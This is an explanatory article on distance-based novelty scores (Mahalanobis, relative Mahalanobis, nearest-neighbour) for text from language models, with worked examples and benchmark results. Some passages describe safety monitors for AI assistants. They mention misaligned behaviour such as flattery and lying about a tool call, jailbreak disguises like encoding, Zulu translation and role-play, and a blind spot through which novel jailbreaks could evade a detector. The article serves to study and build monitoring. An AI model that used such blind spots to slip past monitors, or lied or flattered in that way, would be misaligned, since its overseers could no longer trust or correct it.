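# Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distances as novelty scores for language-model text

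## How a text becomes a vector and then a novelty score

A novelty score measures how little a text resembles a collection of texts chosen as familiar. Such scores are useful for language models because a model can produce far more text than any expert can read. A team with ten thousand outputs and time to read fifty must choose which to read, and one option is to start with the outputs least like those it already knows.

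Most of the research behind these scores is called out-of-distribution detection. A text is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the familiar texts. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, list anomaly detection, outlier detection and novelty detection among the field's other names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that this doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it counts as marked. A distance measures the deviation, and a threshold sets how much counts as marked. Researchers worked on both first with image classifiers, then with text classifiers, and only later with generated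 text, so it matters which setting a result comes from.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarize BBC news articles and then gave it CNN articles. A common failure, which a reviewer might hope to catch, was a summary consisting only of "All images are copyrighted".

### From tokens to one vector

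A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer gives every token a list of d numbers, called its hidden state, which depends on both the token and its context. A text therefore has as many hidden states at each layer as it has tokens.

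Two texts of different length are hard to compare in this form, so the usual step is to average. Ren and colleagues take the hidden states h₁ to h_L at the final layer and compute

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L.

Averaging the hidden states of a text's tokens gives the text's feature vector, or embedding, which is a list of d numbers regardless of the text's length. If a text has three tokens with the hidden states (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2), its feature vector is (2, 2). A summarization model with an encoder, which reads the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary, gives one vector for the input and another for the output.

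Averaging a text's token vectors discards information. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which each text has two tokens and each token is a vector of two numbers. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Novel texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The two kinds of text are easy to tell apart from their tokens, but both average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. This limit applies to every score that starts from an averaged vector, though how often real text behaves like this is an empirical question.

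How well the scores work also depends on which model supplies the vectors. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) scored conversations with an AI assistant. They got better results using hidden states from a model they had trained to recognize unsafe conversations than using hidden states from the same kind of model before that training.

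### The reference set and its shape

The novelty score depends on which familiar texts are chosen as the reference set. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 examples from the BBC data for summarization and 100,000 sentence pairs for translation. To score outputs, they used the human-written summaries and translations as the reference, so a model's text could score high partly because it doesn't read like a person's. Feng and colleagues used only conversations labeled safe. Saghir (2026) notes in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* that out-of-distribution (OOD) here means different from the chosen reference, and that such text may well have been in the model's original training data.

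Each text in the reference set is a point in a space with d dimensions. The mean is the average of all the vectors, which is the center of the cloud of points. The variance of a dimension is the average squared difference between the texts' values on that dimension and their mean, so it is small when nearly all texts have the same value. Covariance measures whether two dimensions vary together. It is positive if texts that are high on one tend to be high on the other, negative if they tend to be low, and near zero if neither holds. The covariance matrix is a table of these variances and covariances, with d rows and d columns. For the translation model in Ren and colleagues' work, d is 512, so the matrix has 131,328 different entries to estimate from the reference set.

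A Gaussian is a bell curve in one dimension, and in several dimensions it is a cloud shaped like a stretched, tilted egg, densest at the mean. The mean sets the egg's position, and the covariance matrix sets its stretch and tilt. Suppose the variance is 9 along the egg's long axis and 1 along a short one. A text 3 units from the mean along the long axis is ordinary, but a text 3 units away along the short axis is farther from the mean along that axis than about 99.7% of the cloud. Straight-line distance from the mean is the same for both texts. It also misses unusual combinations of values. If two dimensions nearly always rise together, a text that is high on one and low on the other is unusual, even when each value is common on its own.

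The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance groups the reference set into labeled classes, such as topics, and measures how far a text lies from the nearest class mean, relative to how much the reference set varies in each direction. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a text's Mahalanobis distance to the reference set minus its distance to a second Gaussian fitted to unlabeled or much broader data. The k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) distance is the distance from a text's vector to the k-th closest vector in the reference set, and it doesn't use a Gaussian.

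Each distance gives a text a single score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, reject a text if its score reaches the threshold and accept it otherwise. Researchers usually set the threshold using only familiar texts, since nobody knows in advance what the novel ones will look like. Hofmann and colleagues describe the common practice of accepting 95% of familiar texts that were not used to fit the score, while Feng and colleagues flag only 1% of the familiar safe conversations. An expert who will read exactly fifty outputs needs no threshold and can rank the outputs by score and read the top fifty.

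### Perplexity, the baseline without a reference set

A language model already produces a number that might serve the same purpose. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarizes how improbable the model found the tokens that actually occur in a text. With p₁ to p_T as the probabilities of its T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T ).

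If a text has two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had a probability of 1/4. We divide by T because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole text, which would otherwise make a long text look strange merely for being long. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tried the probability without this division on text classification data and found it highly sensitive to length.

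Perplexity is the natural baseline because it costs almost nothing. The model computes the probabilities anyway while it writes, and nobody has to collect a reference set, store vectors or estimate a covariance matrix. A distance that can't beat it is hard to justify. (A reference set can still come in: Feng and colleagues first trained a model further on safe conversations, so that its perplexity would reflect those in particular.)

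The perplexity baseline has weaknesses. Ren and colleagues found that the perplexities of their summaries overlapped heavily across sources, and that summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles, the kind the model was trained on. Here too, averaging can hide unusual tokens. Feng and colleagues found that token-by-token perplexity worked well on extreme flattery, where many tokens are unusual, but poorly when an assistant lied about the result of a software call, because the few odd tokens were lost in the average over a long conversation.

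### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers compare scores by checking how well each one separates a set of familiar texts from a set of novel ones. The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel text scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half.

In a small example, 19 familiar texts have the scores 1 through 19, and a twentieth scores 40. Of 20 novel texts, one scores 4.5, one scores 10.5 and the other eighteen score between 21 and 39. The text at 4.5 scores higher than 4 familiar texts, the text at 10.5 scores higher than 10, and each of the other eighteen scores higher than 19. The novel text therefore has the higher score in 356 of the 400 possible pairs of a novel and a familiar text, which is an AUROC of 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a value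 below 0.5 means that novel texts tend to score lower than familiar ones.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. In the same example, a threshold of 20 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar texts, which is 95%. It also accepts two of the 20 novel texts, so the FPR95 is 10%.

That calculation treats familiar texts as the positive class. Many papers instead treat novel texts as the positive class, setting the threshold to catch 95% of them and reporting the share of familiar texts it flags. With the same scores, the threshold has to drop to 10.5 to catch 19 of the 20 novel texts. It then flags ten of the 20 familiar texts, so the FPR95 becomes 50%.

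The choice of positive class can change which score looks better. Podolskiy and colleagues point out that earlier papers disagree on this choice, and they report results both ways. In one of their tests, the novel texts are requests to a dialogue assistant that fit none of the 150 intents it supports. For one network, the Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 16.4% with novel requests as positive and 27.8% with familiar ones. A simpler score, based on the same network's confidence in its answer, has 26.4% and 24.4%. The distance is therefore 10 points better under the first convention and 3.4 points worse under the second.

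Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat novel examples as the positive class for both images and text. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, does the same. Lang and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues treat familiar texts as positive. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), who work on images of ships, complain in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that papers cite one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so. Below, FPR95 means the share of novel texts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

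A score can have a good AUROC or FPR95 and still flag mostly familiar text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are novel and a score has an FPR95 of 10%. The threshold flags 90 of the novel outputs, but also 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones (5%), so fewer than one in six flagged outputs is novel. A high AUROC can also come largely from differences in text length. On a collection of spam and ordinary text messages, Saghir found that one score computed from a model's internal states had an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 when the messages compared were of similar length.

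### Unusual, from another source, or wrong

These measures count a text as a hit if it comes from a different dataset. An expert usually cares whether the text is bad, while the distance measures whether the text's vector is unusual. These three properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier can be a rare member of the familiar distribution. The only obituary of a chess composer in a news archive would be an example. A text from another source can also have an ordinary vector. Li and colleagues show this problem with images. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC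 of only 0.537.

Results depend heavily on how different the other source is, so researchers distinguish near from far OOD. In Ren and colleagues' summarization tests, articles from other news publishers are near, while online forum threads and chat dialogues are far. Arora and colleagues classify shifts by what has changed. In a background shift, the setting changes but the task's cues stay the same, as when a model that judges film reviews receives book reviews. In a semantic shift, the meaning relevant to the task is new, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers.

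Their experiments on text classification also show that a model can classify text from a different source just as accurately. They took a model that judges whether short film reviews are positive and gave it Yelp reviews of businesses. Perplexity separated the two sources almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987, but the model's accuracy was 94.4% on the Yelp reviews and 93.8% on the film reviews, so an expert reading the flagged cases would have found no more errors than usual. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, a change of source was almost as easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.946, but accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%.

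Feng and colleagues separate two questions, "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?". They translated harmless conversations into Swahili and passed them to a monitor that combined a safety classifier with the Mahalanobis distance. The monitor flagged 98.4% of them, while the safety classifier alone flagged none. When they added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many unsafe conversations as before. A few examples can therefore be enough to prevent most false alarms of this kind, provided someone has checked that the examples are harmless.

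Distance scores have more trouble with bad text that resembles the reference text. Saghir measured how far hateful tweets lie from a reference set of ordinary ones, using nine features that track how a model's internal states change as it processes text. The AUROC was 0.444, so the hateful tweets tended to score as more familiar than the ordinary ones. A simple classifier with access to labels reached 0.644 on the same features, so they did contain useful information. The center of the hateful tweets was further from the reference mean, but the tweets clustered so tightly around that center that many still lay closer to the mean than the widely scattered ordinary tweets did. On spam, the same distance ranked the texts in the intended direction.

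## Class-conditional Mahalanobis distance

A single mean can describe a varied reference set badly. If half the familiar texts are weather questions and half are requests to move money, the mean lies between the two groups, possibly where there are no texts. The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance (MD) gives each group its own mean. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed it for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and text researchers have adopted their formulas almost unchanged.

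### Computing the distance

Lee and colleagues start with a trained image classifier and take each image's feature vector z from the layer just before the final classification layer. The first three steps use only the reference set, and the last two score a new example.

1. For each class c, average the feature vectors of its examples to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every reference vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences together.
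3. Invert Σ to get Σ⁻¹.
4. For a new vector z, compute the distance to every class: MD_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
5. Take the smallest of these distances as the novelty score.

In one dimension, the formula in step 4 reduces to (z − μ_c)² divided by the variance, which is the squared number of standard deviations between the example and the class mean. In d dimensions, multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix replaces dividing by the variance and also accounts for dimensions that vary together. Strictly speaking, the Mahalanobis distance is the square root of this expression, but most papers on novelty scores omit the root, which does not change the ranking.

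The image results that made the method popular include two additions to the plain distance. In one test, the familiar images were small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and the novel ones were house numbers (SVHN). The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.899 for the network's confidence in its answer. The best version, which also shifted each image slightly in the direction that lowers its distance and combined the scores of several layers, reached 0.991. The plain distance did worse than ODIN, an improved confidence score, which reached 0.967. Work on text mostly uses the plain distance, so 0.939 is the fairer starting point.

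### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the reference set has two classes with means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and their shared covariance matrix is the identity. Within each class, each dimension then has a variance of 1 and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, so MD is the squared Euclidean distance.

| Point | MD to the left class | MD to the right class | Score (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0, 0) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
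| Q = (3, 3) | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| R = (3, 10) | 136 | 100 | 100 |

P and Q have the same score for different reasons. P lies halfway between the classes and could belong to either. Q clearly belongs to the right-hand class, but it is three standard deviations from that class's mean in the vertical direction, which doesn't help tell the classes apart. R is much further out in the same direction.

A classifier's confidence orders the three points differently. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, P has a probability of 0.5 of belonging to each class. Q and R have the same probability of belonging to the right class, about one part in 66 million below 1. A reviewer who looked for low confidence would read P and skip R. Lee and colleagues give one reason to prefer distance, which is that a classifier can be confident about an abnormal example if it lies far from the boundary between classes.

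### The Gaussian behind the formula

MD comes from the formula for a Gaussian's probability density. For a class with mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ in d dimensions,

−log p(z) = ½ MD_c(z) + ½ log |Σ| + (d/2) log 2π.

Here |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which grows with the volume of the Gaussian's ellipsoid. Li (2022) derives this in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*. The last two terms are the same for every text, so MD ranks texts by how improbable they are under the Gaussian.

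That equivalence is only useful if the feature vectors are roughly Gaussian. Li defends the assumption as a default, since among all distributions with a given mean and covariance matrix the Gaussian has the highest entropy and so assumes the least. (Real feature vectors often have heavier tails than this.)

Lee and colleagues argue more specifically from softmax, the function that classifiers use to turn their raw outputs into probabilities. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, where class c has weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and an offset of −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c plus the log of the class's frequency. A network trained with softmax might therefore have learned features that are Gaussian within each class.

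Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on classes with other distributions, so its features need not be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues assigned each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and found about the same accuracy as with softmax on three image datasets. This is decent evidence that the class means and the boundaries between classes are in the right places. However, a novelty score depends on how the distance behaves far from every class, which classification accuracy on familiar images hardly tests.

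The derivation also explains why MD separates Q from R in the example but the classifier's confidence doesn't. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z appears in the density of every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares classes. MD includes this term, which is 18 for Q and 109 for R.

### Which directions count most

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the egg, at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its axis. If l_i is the difference between z and the class mean along axis i, then

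MD_c(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d.

Suppose two dimensions each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Their covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.9 along the diagonal on which they rise together and 0.1 along the perpendicular diagonal. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a squared straight-line distance of 8 from a mean at (0, 0). However, (2, 2) lies on the first diagonal and has an MD of 8/1.9, or about 4.2, while (2, −2) lies on the second and has an MD of 8/0.1, or 80. MD can therefore detect unusual combinations of values that straight-line distance misses.

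For a member of a Gaussian class, each term in the sum averages 1, so the distance to the class mean averages d. A score of 768 is therefore ordinary for a model with 768 feature dimensions, and raw scores from models of different sizes aren't comparable.

A direction in which the familiar texts hardly vary can dominate the score. If the variance along it is 0.01, a deviation of 1 adds 100 to a text's score, as much as R's entire distance in the example. Whether this helps or hurts depends on the directions in which novel texts differ from familiar ones and on how accurately such small variances can be estimated from the reference set.

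### Why the classes share one covariance matrix

*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that if each class has its own covariance matrix, the determinant term in the density differs between classes, so MD alone does not compare them fairly. For example, in one dimension, a text might lie 3 units from the mean of a class with standard deviation 1 and 200 units from the mean of a class with standard deviation 100. Its MD is 9 to the narrow class and 4 to the broad class, although its density is about eight times higher under the narrow one. Without a correction, a broad class would make a lot of distant text look familiar.

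The other problem is a shortage of data. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than there are dimensions has no inverse. CLINC150, a dataset of dialogue-assistant requests, has 15,000 training examples across 150 intents, or 100 per intent. If the features have 768 dimensions, a covariance matrix estimated from one intent's 100 examples can't be inverted, but one estimated from all 15,000 pooled examples can be.

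Class-conditional Mahalanobis distance assumes that every class has the same shape. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call this implausible for image classifiers. The final layer of these networks compares directions, so the images of each class tend to spread outward from the origin in their own direction, and no single shape fits every class.

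They then asked why the distance works anyway, using the same test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. They discarded the labels and fitted one marginal Gaussian to all the familiar images. This gave an AUROC of 0.939, the same as with classes, so the class means were contributing little. They also split the sum over eigenvectors into the nine directions with the most variance, which explain about 70% of it, and the other 503. A classifier that used only the nine was as accurate as one that used all 512 (94.1%). For detecting novel images, however, the nine gave an AUROC of only 0.881, while the other 503 gave 0.941. The useful signal was in directions that the classifier barely needs, as with R in the example.

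House numbers look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles, so this was an easy case of far-OOD detection. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found the reverse when familiar and novel images came from two similar photograph collections. The novel images stood out in the directions with the most variance, and the many remaining directions mostly added noise. They proposed relative Mahalanobis distance to address this problem.

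### Intent classification with RoBERTa

The best-known early results on text come from intent classification, the task of recognizing what a user wants from a dialogue assistant. Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text-encoding transformer from 2019, to classify intents. They compared MD on its feature vectors with softmax confidence from the same kind of model. They tested on CLINC150, ROSTD (12 intents) and SNIPS (seven intents), treating about a quarter of the SNIPS data as novel.

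| Dataset | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, MD | FPR95, confidence | FPR95, MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 18.2% | 11.2% |

MD has the best AUROC in every comparison, though the differences are small and the SNIPS results varied a lot with the choice of novel intents. With an older convolutional network in place of RoBERTa, MD did worse than confidence on SNIPS, at 0.871 against 0.937. MD's advantage therefore depends on the feature vectors as well as the formula.

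Podolskiy and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's results to the shape of its feature space after fine-tuning. They compared class means by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. On CLINC150, the average similarity between two class means was 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with an average of 0.35 for the convolutional network. RoBERTa's class means also had nearly the same length, and individual requests had an average similarity of 0.96 to their own class mean. The familiar requests therefore form 150 tight clusters at nearly right angles to one another.

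When familiar requests form 150 tight clusters in a space of many more dimensions, they vary mainly along about 150 directions, and a request that deviates in any other direction gets a high score. Podolskiy and colleagues plotted the terms of the eigenvector sum and found this pattern only for the fine-tuned RoBERTa, not for RoBERTa before fine-tuning or for the convolutional network.

In a 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues tested MD on the CLINC150 task using BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa. Fine-tuning on the intents raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.979. A model trained only to generate text hasn't been trained to group its outputs into tight classes, so the strong intent results may not transfer to it.

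Some of the method's mistakes on intents involved novel requests that resembled familiar ones. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message", which the assistant doesn't support. On SNIPS, results dropped sharply when one of two closely related intents was familiar and the other novel, as with searching for film screenings and searching for creative works. Some of the worst errors were labeling mistakes, such as a weather question marked as novel even though the assistant supports weather questions.

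Fine-tuning can also remove differences that a novelty score depends on. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether short film reviews are positive, then used IMDB reviews as the novel texts. The task was the same, but the reviews differed in length and style. Class-conditional MD had an AUROC of only 0.699 when computed on the feature vector the classifier uses, which comes from a single special token in the last layer. Averaging over all tokens and all layers instead raised the AUROC to 0.976. On novel intents from CLINC150, the same change barely raised the AUROC (0.976 to 0.979), presumably because fine-tuning had already kept the information that distinguishes intents.

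### What counts as a class in generated text

Summaries and chat replies don't come with class labels, and training a text generator doesn't require them. Anyone who wants to use MD on generated text has to define the classes or do without them.

**One marginal Gaussian.** For summarization and translation, Ren and colleagues (2022) fitted one Gaussian to the inputs and another to the reference outputs, without dividing either into classes. This needs no labels and gives each covariance estimate as much data as possible. However, it assumes that familiar text forms a single cloud, so that the space between two groups is as familiar as the groups themselves. In the two-class example with equally large classes, the marginal Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0), a horizontal variance of 10 and a vertical variance of 1. The scores become 0 for P, 9.9 for Q and 100.9 for R. R still stands out, but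 P now has the lowest possible score, even though it is three standard deviations from both classes.

Li's thesis tested what kinds of anomalies a single Gaussian can detect in text. Li fitted one to the vectors of individual tokens in ordinary British English, separately for each layer of RoBERTa and two similar models, then scored pairs of sentences, one normal and one with something wrong in it. With RoBERTa, grammatical errors raised the score from relatively early layers, and oddities of meaning raised it in later ones. Violations of common sense didn't raise it at any layer, although the model's own word probabilities did reflect them to some extent. The score may therefore miss fluent nonsense. However, the test sentences came from linguists and templates, and text that a model generates may go wrong in other ways.

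**Clusters.** An algorithm can divide the reference set into groups of similar texts, which then serve as classes. This assumes that the groups are real and that their number is about right. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that too few clusters mix different kinds of text, while too many leave too little data to estimate a covariance matrix for each.

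They also tested whether using several clusters helps on generated text. They took feature vectors from the last token of language models' own responses and used about 206,000 safe examples per model as the reference set. They then measured how well each score separated unsafe material from safe. Over five models with at least 8 billion parameters, a single Gaussian had an average AUROC of 0.893, and a mixture of several Gaussians had 0.903. The difference varied by model. The mixture was clearly better for GPT-oss-20B (0.925 against 0.843) and clearly worse for Gemma 4 26B (0.861 against 0.901). A method that used the straight-line distance to the nearest of several cluster centers averaged only 0.692. That method also learned its own representation of the text, so the distance wasn't the only thing that differed, but the result suggests that having several centers doesn't make up for ignoring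 the covariance.

The person collecting outputs often knows which prompt or task produced each one, and can use that as the class label. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell et al., 2026) does this with templates for problems in school mathematics, finance and engineering, in which the names and numbers change but the solution method stays the same. It fits a Gaussian to 200 correct responses for each template, then scores further responses to the same template. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a wrong answer had a higher MD than a correct one with a probability of 0.74 to 0.80, depending on the dataset. Perplexity was slightly worse than chance, at 0.44 to 0.48.

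Detecting wrong outputs is more useful than detecting a change of dataset, but it requires more from the user, who needs known correct answers for every task. It may not require a model's feature vectors. Counting the token changes needed to turn a response into the nearest correct one did almost as well, at 0.70 to 0.78.

Mondorf and colleagues measure the distance from a response to its own task, whereas Lee and colleagues take the minimum distance over all classes. In the two-class example, a response at (3, 0) to a task from the left class has a distance of 36 from that class, but its minimum distance is 0. Taking the minimum would therefore miss a response that looks ordinary but answers the wrong question. Each task can have its own covariance matrix, provided the reviewer only compares responses to the same task. But 200 responses are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix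 for a model with thousands of feature dimensions, so the matrix needs some form of correction.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) apply the original method with two classes in *AdaptiveGuard*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. They then computed a mean for each label and one shared covariance matrix, and flagged any prompt whose distance to the nearer mean exceeded the 99th percentile of the training prompts. The novel texts were 1,050 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request by, for example, encoding it, translating it into Zulu or wrapping it in a role-play. The detector caught 95.5% of them, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

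Those figures are for prompts, and they somewhat overstate how well the distance works. GPT-2 was trained to separate 17,176 other jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. All the ordinary training prompts were under 100 characters long, and several of the disguises add a lot of text, so length may explain part of the result.

With these two classes, a familiar kind of harmful prompt gets a low score because it lies close to the unsafe mean. The distance therefore can't replace the safety classifier, and Yang and colleagues use both. With the safe-only reference set of Feng and colleagues, harmful text of a known kind may score high. Adding MD and perplexity to the safety classifier raised average recall on misaligned conversations by 7 percentage points. MD helped most on the datasets whose vectors lay furthest from the line between safe and unsafe conversations. Like R, those conversations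 lie far out in a direction that the classifier doesn't use.

A user can add classes, however the classes are defined. Lee and colleagues showed with images that adding a class requires only computing its mean and slightly updating the shared covariance matrix, without retraining the network. An expert could add a group of harmless high-scoring outputs as a class in the same way. This works best when the group is large enough to give a reliable mean, but rare kinds of text often have too few examples.

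## Relative Mahalanobis distance

The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance (MD) adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space. If novel texts differ from familiar ones in only a few directions, random variation in the others can hide the difference. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is meant to remove that variation by subtracting a second Mahalanobis distance, measured to a background Gaussian.

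### How many ordinary dimensions hide one unusual one

If the feature vectors have 1,024 dimensions and familiar texts are exactly Gaussian, MD is a sum of 1,024 squared standard normal values, which follows a chi-square distribution. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for the states that a reinforcement learning agent observes, and the same mathematics applies to texts. The scores of familiar texts then have a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of √2048, or about 45.

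Now take novel texts that lie 3 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and are ordinary in the rest. A score that used only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.97. In the full sum, the shift adds an average of 9 to a score that already varies by 45 from text to text, and the AUROC falls to 0.56. If a shift adds δ to the average score and the number of dimensions d is large,

AUROC ≈ Φ( δ / (2√(d + δ)) ),

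where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. With 1,024 dimensions, a text would have to be about 10.5 standard deviations out in a single direction for the AUROC to reach 0.95. A shift of only 0.3 standard deviations in every direction adds 92 and gives 0.92. MD is therefore much better at finding texts that differ slightly in everything than texts that differ a lot in one respect. This may be why it does well on far-OOD data, which tends to differ in many ways at once.

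This dilution occurred in the near-OOD image test that led Ren and colleagues to propose RMD in 2021. The familiar images showed 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) and the novel ones showed ten others (CIFAR-10). Novel images stood out only in the 120 directions with the most variance. The remaining directions made up a large part of the total distance, and the AUROC was only 0.750.

Dropping the uninformative directions helps if one knows which they are. When the distance was summed over only the directions with the most variance, the AUROC peaked at 0.797 with 76 directions and fell as more were added. But the number 76 was found by testing on the novel images, which a user would not have in advance.

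They also built a simulation that makes the cause easy to see. Two classes have means at −1 and 1 in the first of 1,024 dimensions and at 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. The novel points are centered on −3 and 3 in the first dimension, so they are typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. MD still had an AUROC of only 0.831. The formula above, with δ = 64, gives 0.834.

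### Subtracting a background fitted to the same data

The remedy in the 2021 paper uses the reference set twice. We can call it class-based RMD, since it needs class labels.

1. Compute the class means μ_c and the shared covariance matrix Σ, as for MD.
2. Ignore the labels and compute one mean μ₀ and one covariance matrix Σ₀ for the whole reference set. This is the background Gaussian.
3. For a new vector z, compute RMD(z) = min_c MD_c(z) − MD₀(z), where MD₀ is the distance to the background Gaussian.

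If all the classes have the same mean in some direction, that direction contributes equally to both distances and cancels out. The method needs no extra data or tuning.

In the two-class example from the previous section, the background Gaussian is the marginal one, with mean (0, 0), horizontal variance 10 and vertical variance 1. The table adds a new point S and a typical familiar text at the right-hand class mean.

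| Point | MD | Distance to background | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean (3, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| P = (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| S = (6, 0) | 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Q = (3, 3) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| R = (3, 10) | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |

P, S and Q have the same MD, but RMD gives high scores only to P, which lies between the classes, and S, which lies beyond one of them on the same line. Q and R score no higher than a text at the class mean. R is ten standard deviations from that mean, yet a reviewer who chose texts by RMD would never read it.

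RMD raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 1.000 in the simulation and from 0.750 to 0.811 on the CIFAR images. When Ren and colleagues used only the distance to the background Gaussian on those images, the AUROC was 0.529. That distance carried almost no information about novelty, so subtracting it removed mostly noise. The classifier's confidence, a simple baseline, already reached 0.801, so RMD improved on it only slightly.

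They also replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, neural networks that can represent other shapes of distribution. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 0.761 to 0.783, so it also works without Gaussians, though less well here.

The perfect score in the simulation depends on the novel points lying in the one direction that separates the classes. If they were eight standard deviations out in any other direction, MD would still have an AUROC of about 0.83, but RMD would do no better than chance.

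### At most K − 1 directions

R's low score follows from how the two covariance matrices are related. The variation in the whole reference set is the variation within classes plus the variation between class means:

Σ₀ = Σ + B, where B = Σ_c (N_c/N)(μ_c − μ₀)(μ_c − μ₀)ᵀ.

In the formula for B, Σ_c sums over classes, N_c is the number of texts in class c, and N is the total number of texts. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) call B the between-class scatter in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. In the example, B is 9 horizontally and 0 vertically, so the background variances are 10 and 1.

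We can rescale the space so that Σ becomes the identity, rotate it so that the axes are the eigenvectors of the rescaled B, and put the origin at μ₀. Let u_i be the text's coordinate on axis i, m_ci the class mean's coordinate, and b_i the between-class variance. Then

RMD_c(z) = Σ_i [ (u_i − m_ci)² − u_i² / (1 + b_i) ],

where Σ_i means a sum over axes. If b_i is 0, every class mean has the same coordinate as the background mean, so m_ci is 0 and the term becomes u_i² − u_i², which is 0 for every text.

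With K classes, the K differences μ_c − μ₀ have a weighted sum of zero, so they span at most K − 1 directions. This means at most K − 1 terms remain after the subtraction. With a single class, no terms remain, so RMD is zero for every text.

This is a severe limit when there are few classes. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) uses 768-dimensional RoBERTa features for CLINC150, which has 150 intents. RMD would use at most 149 directions and ignore the other 619. For a detector like AdaptiveGuard, whose only classes are safe and unsafe prompts, RMD would keep a single direction. A new kind of jailbreak that differed from both classes along some other direction would look ordinary.

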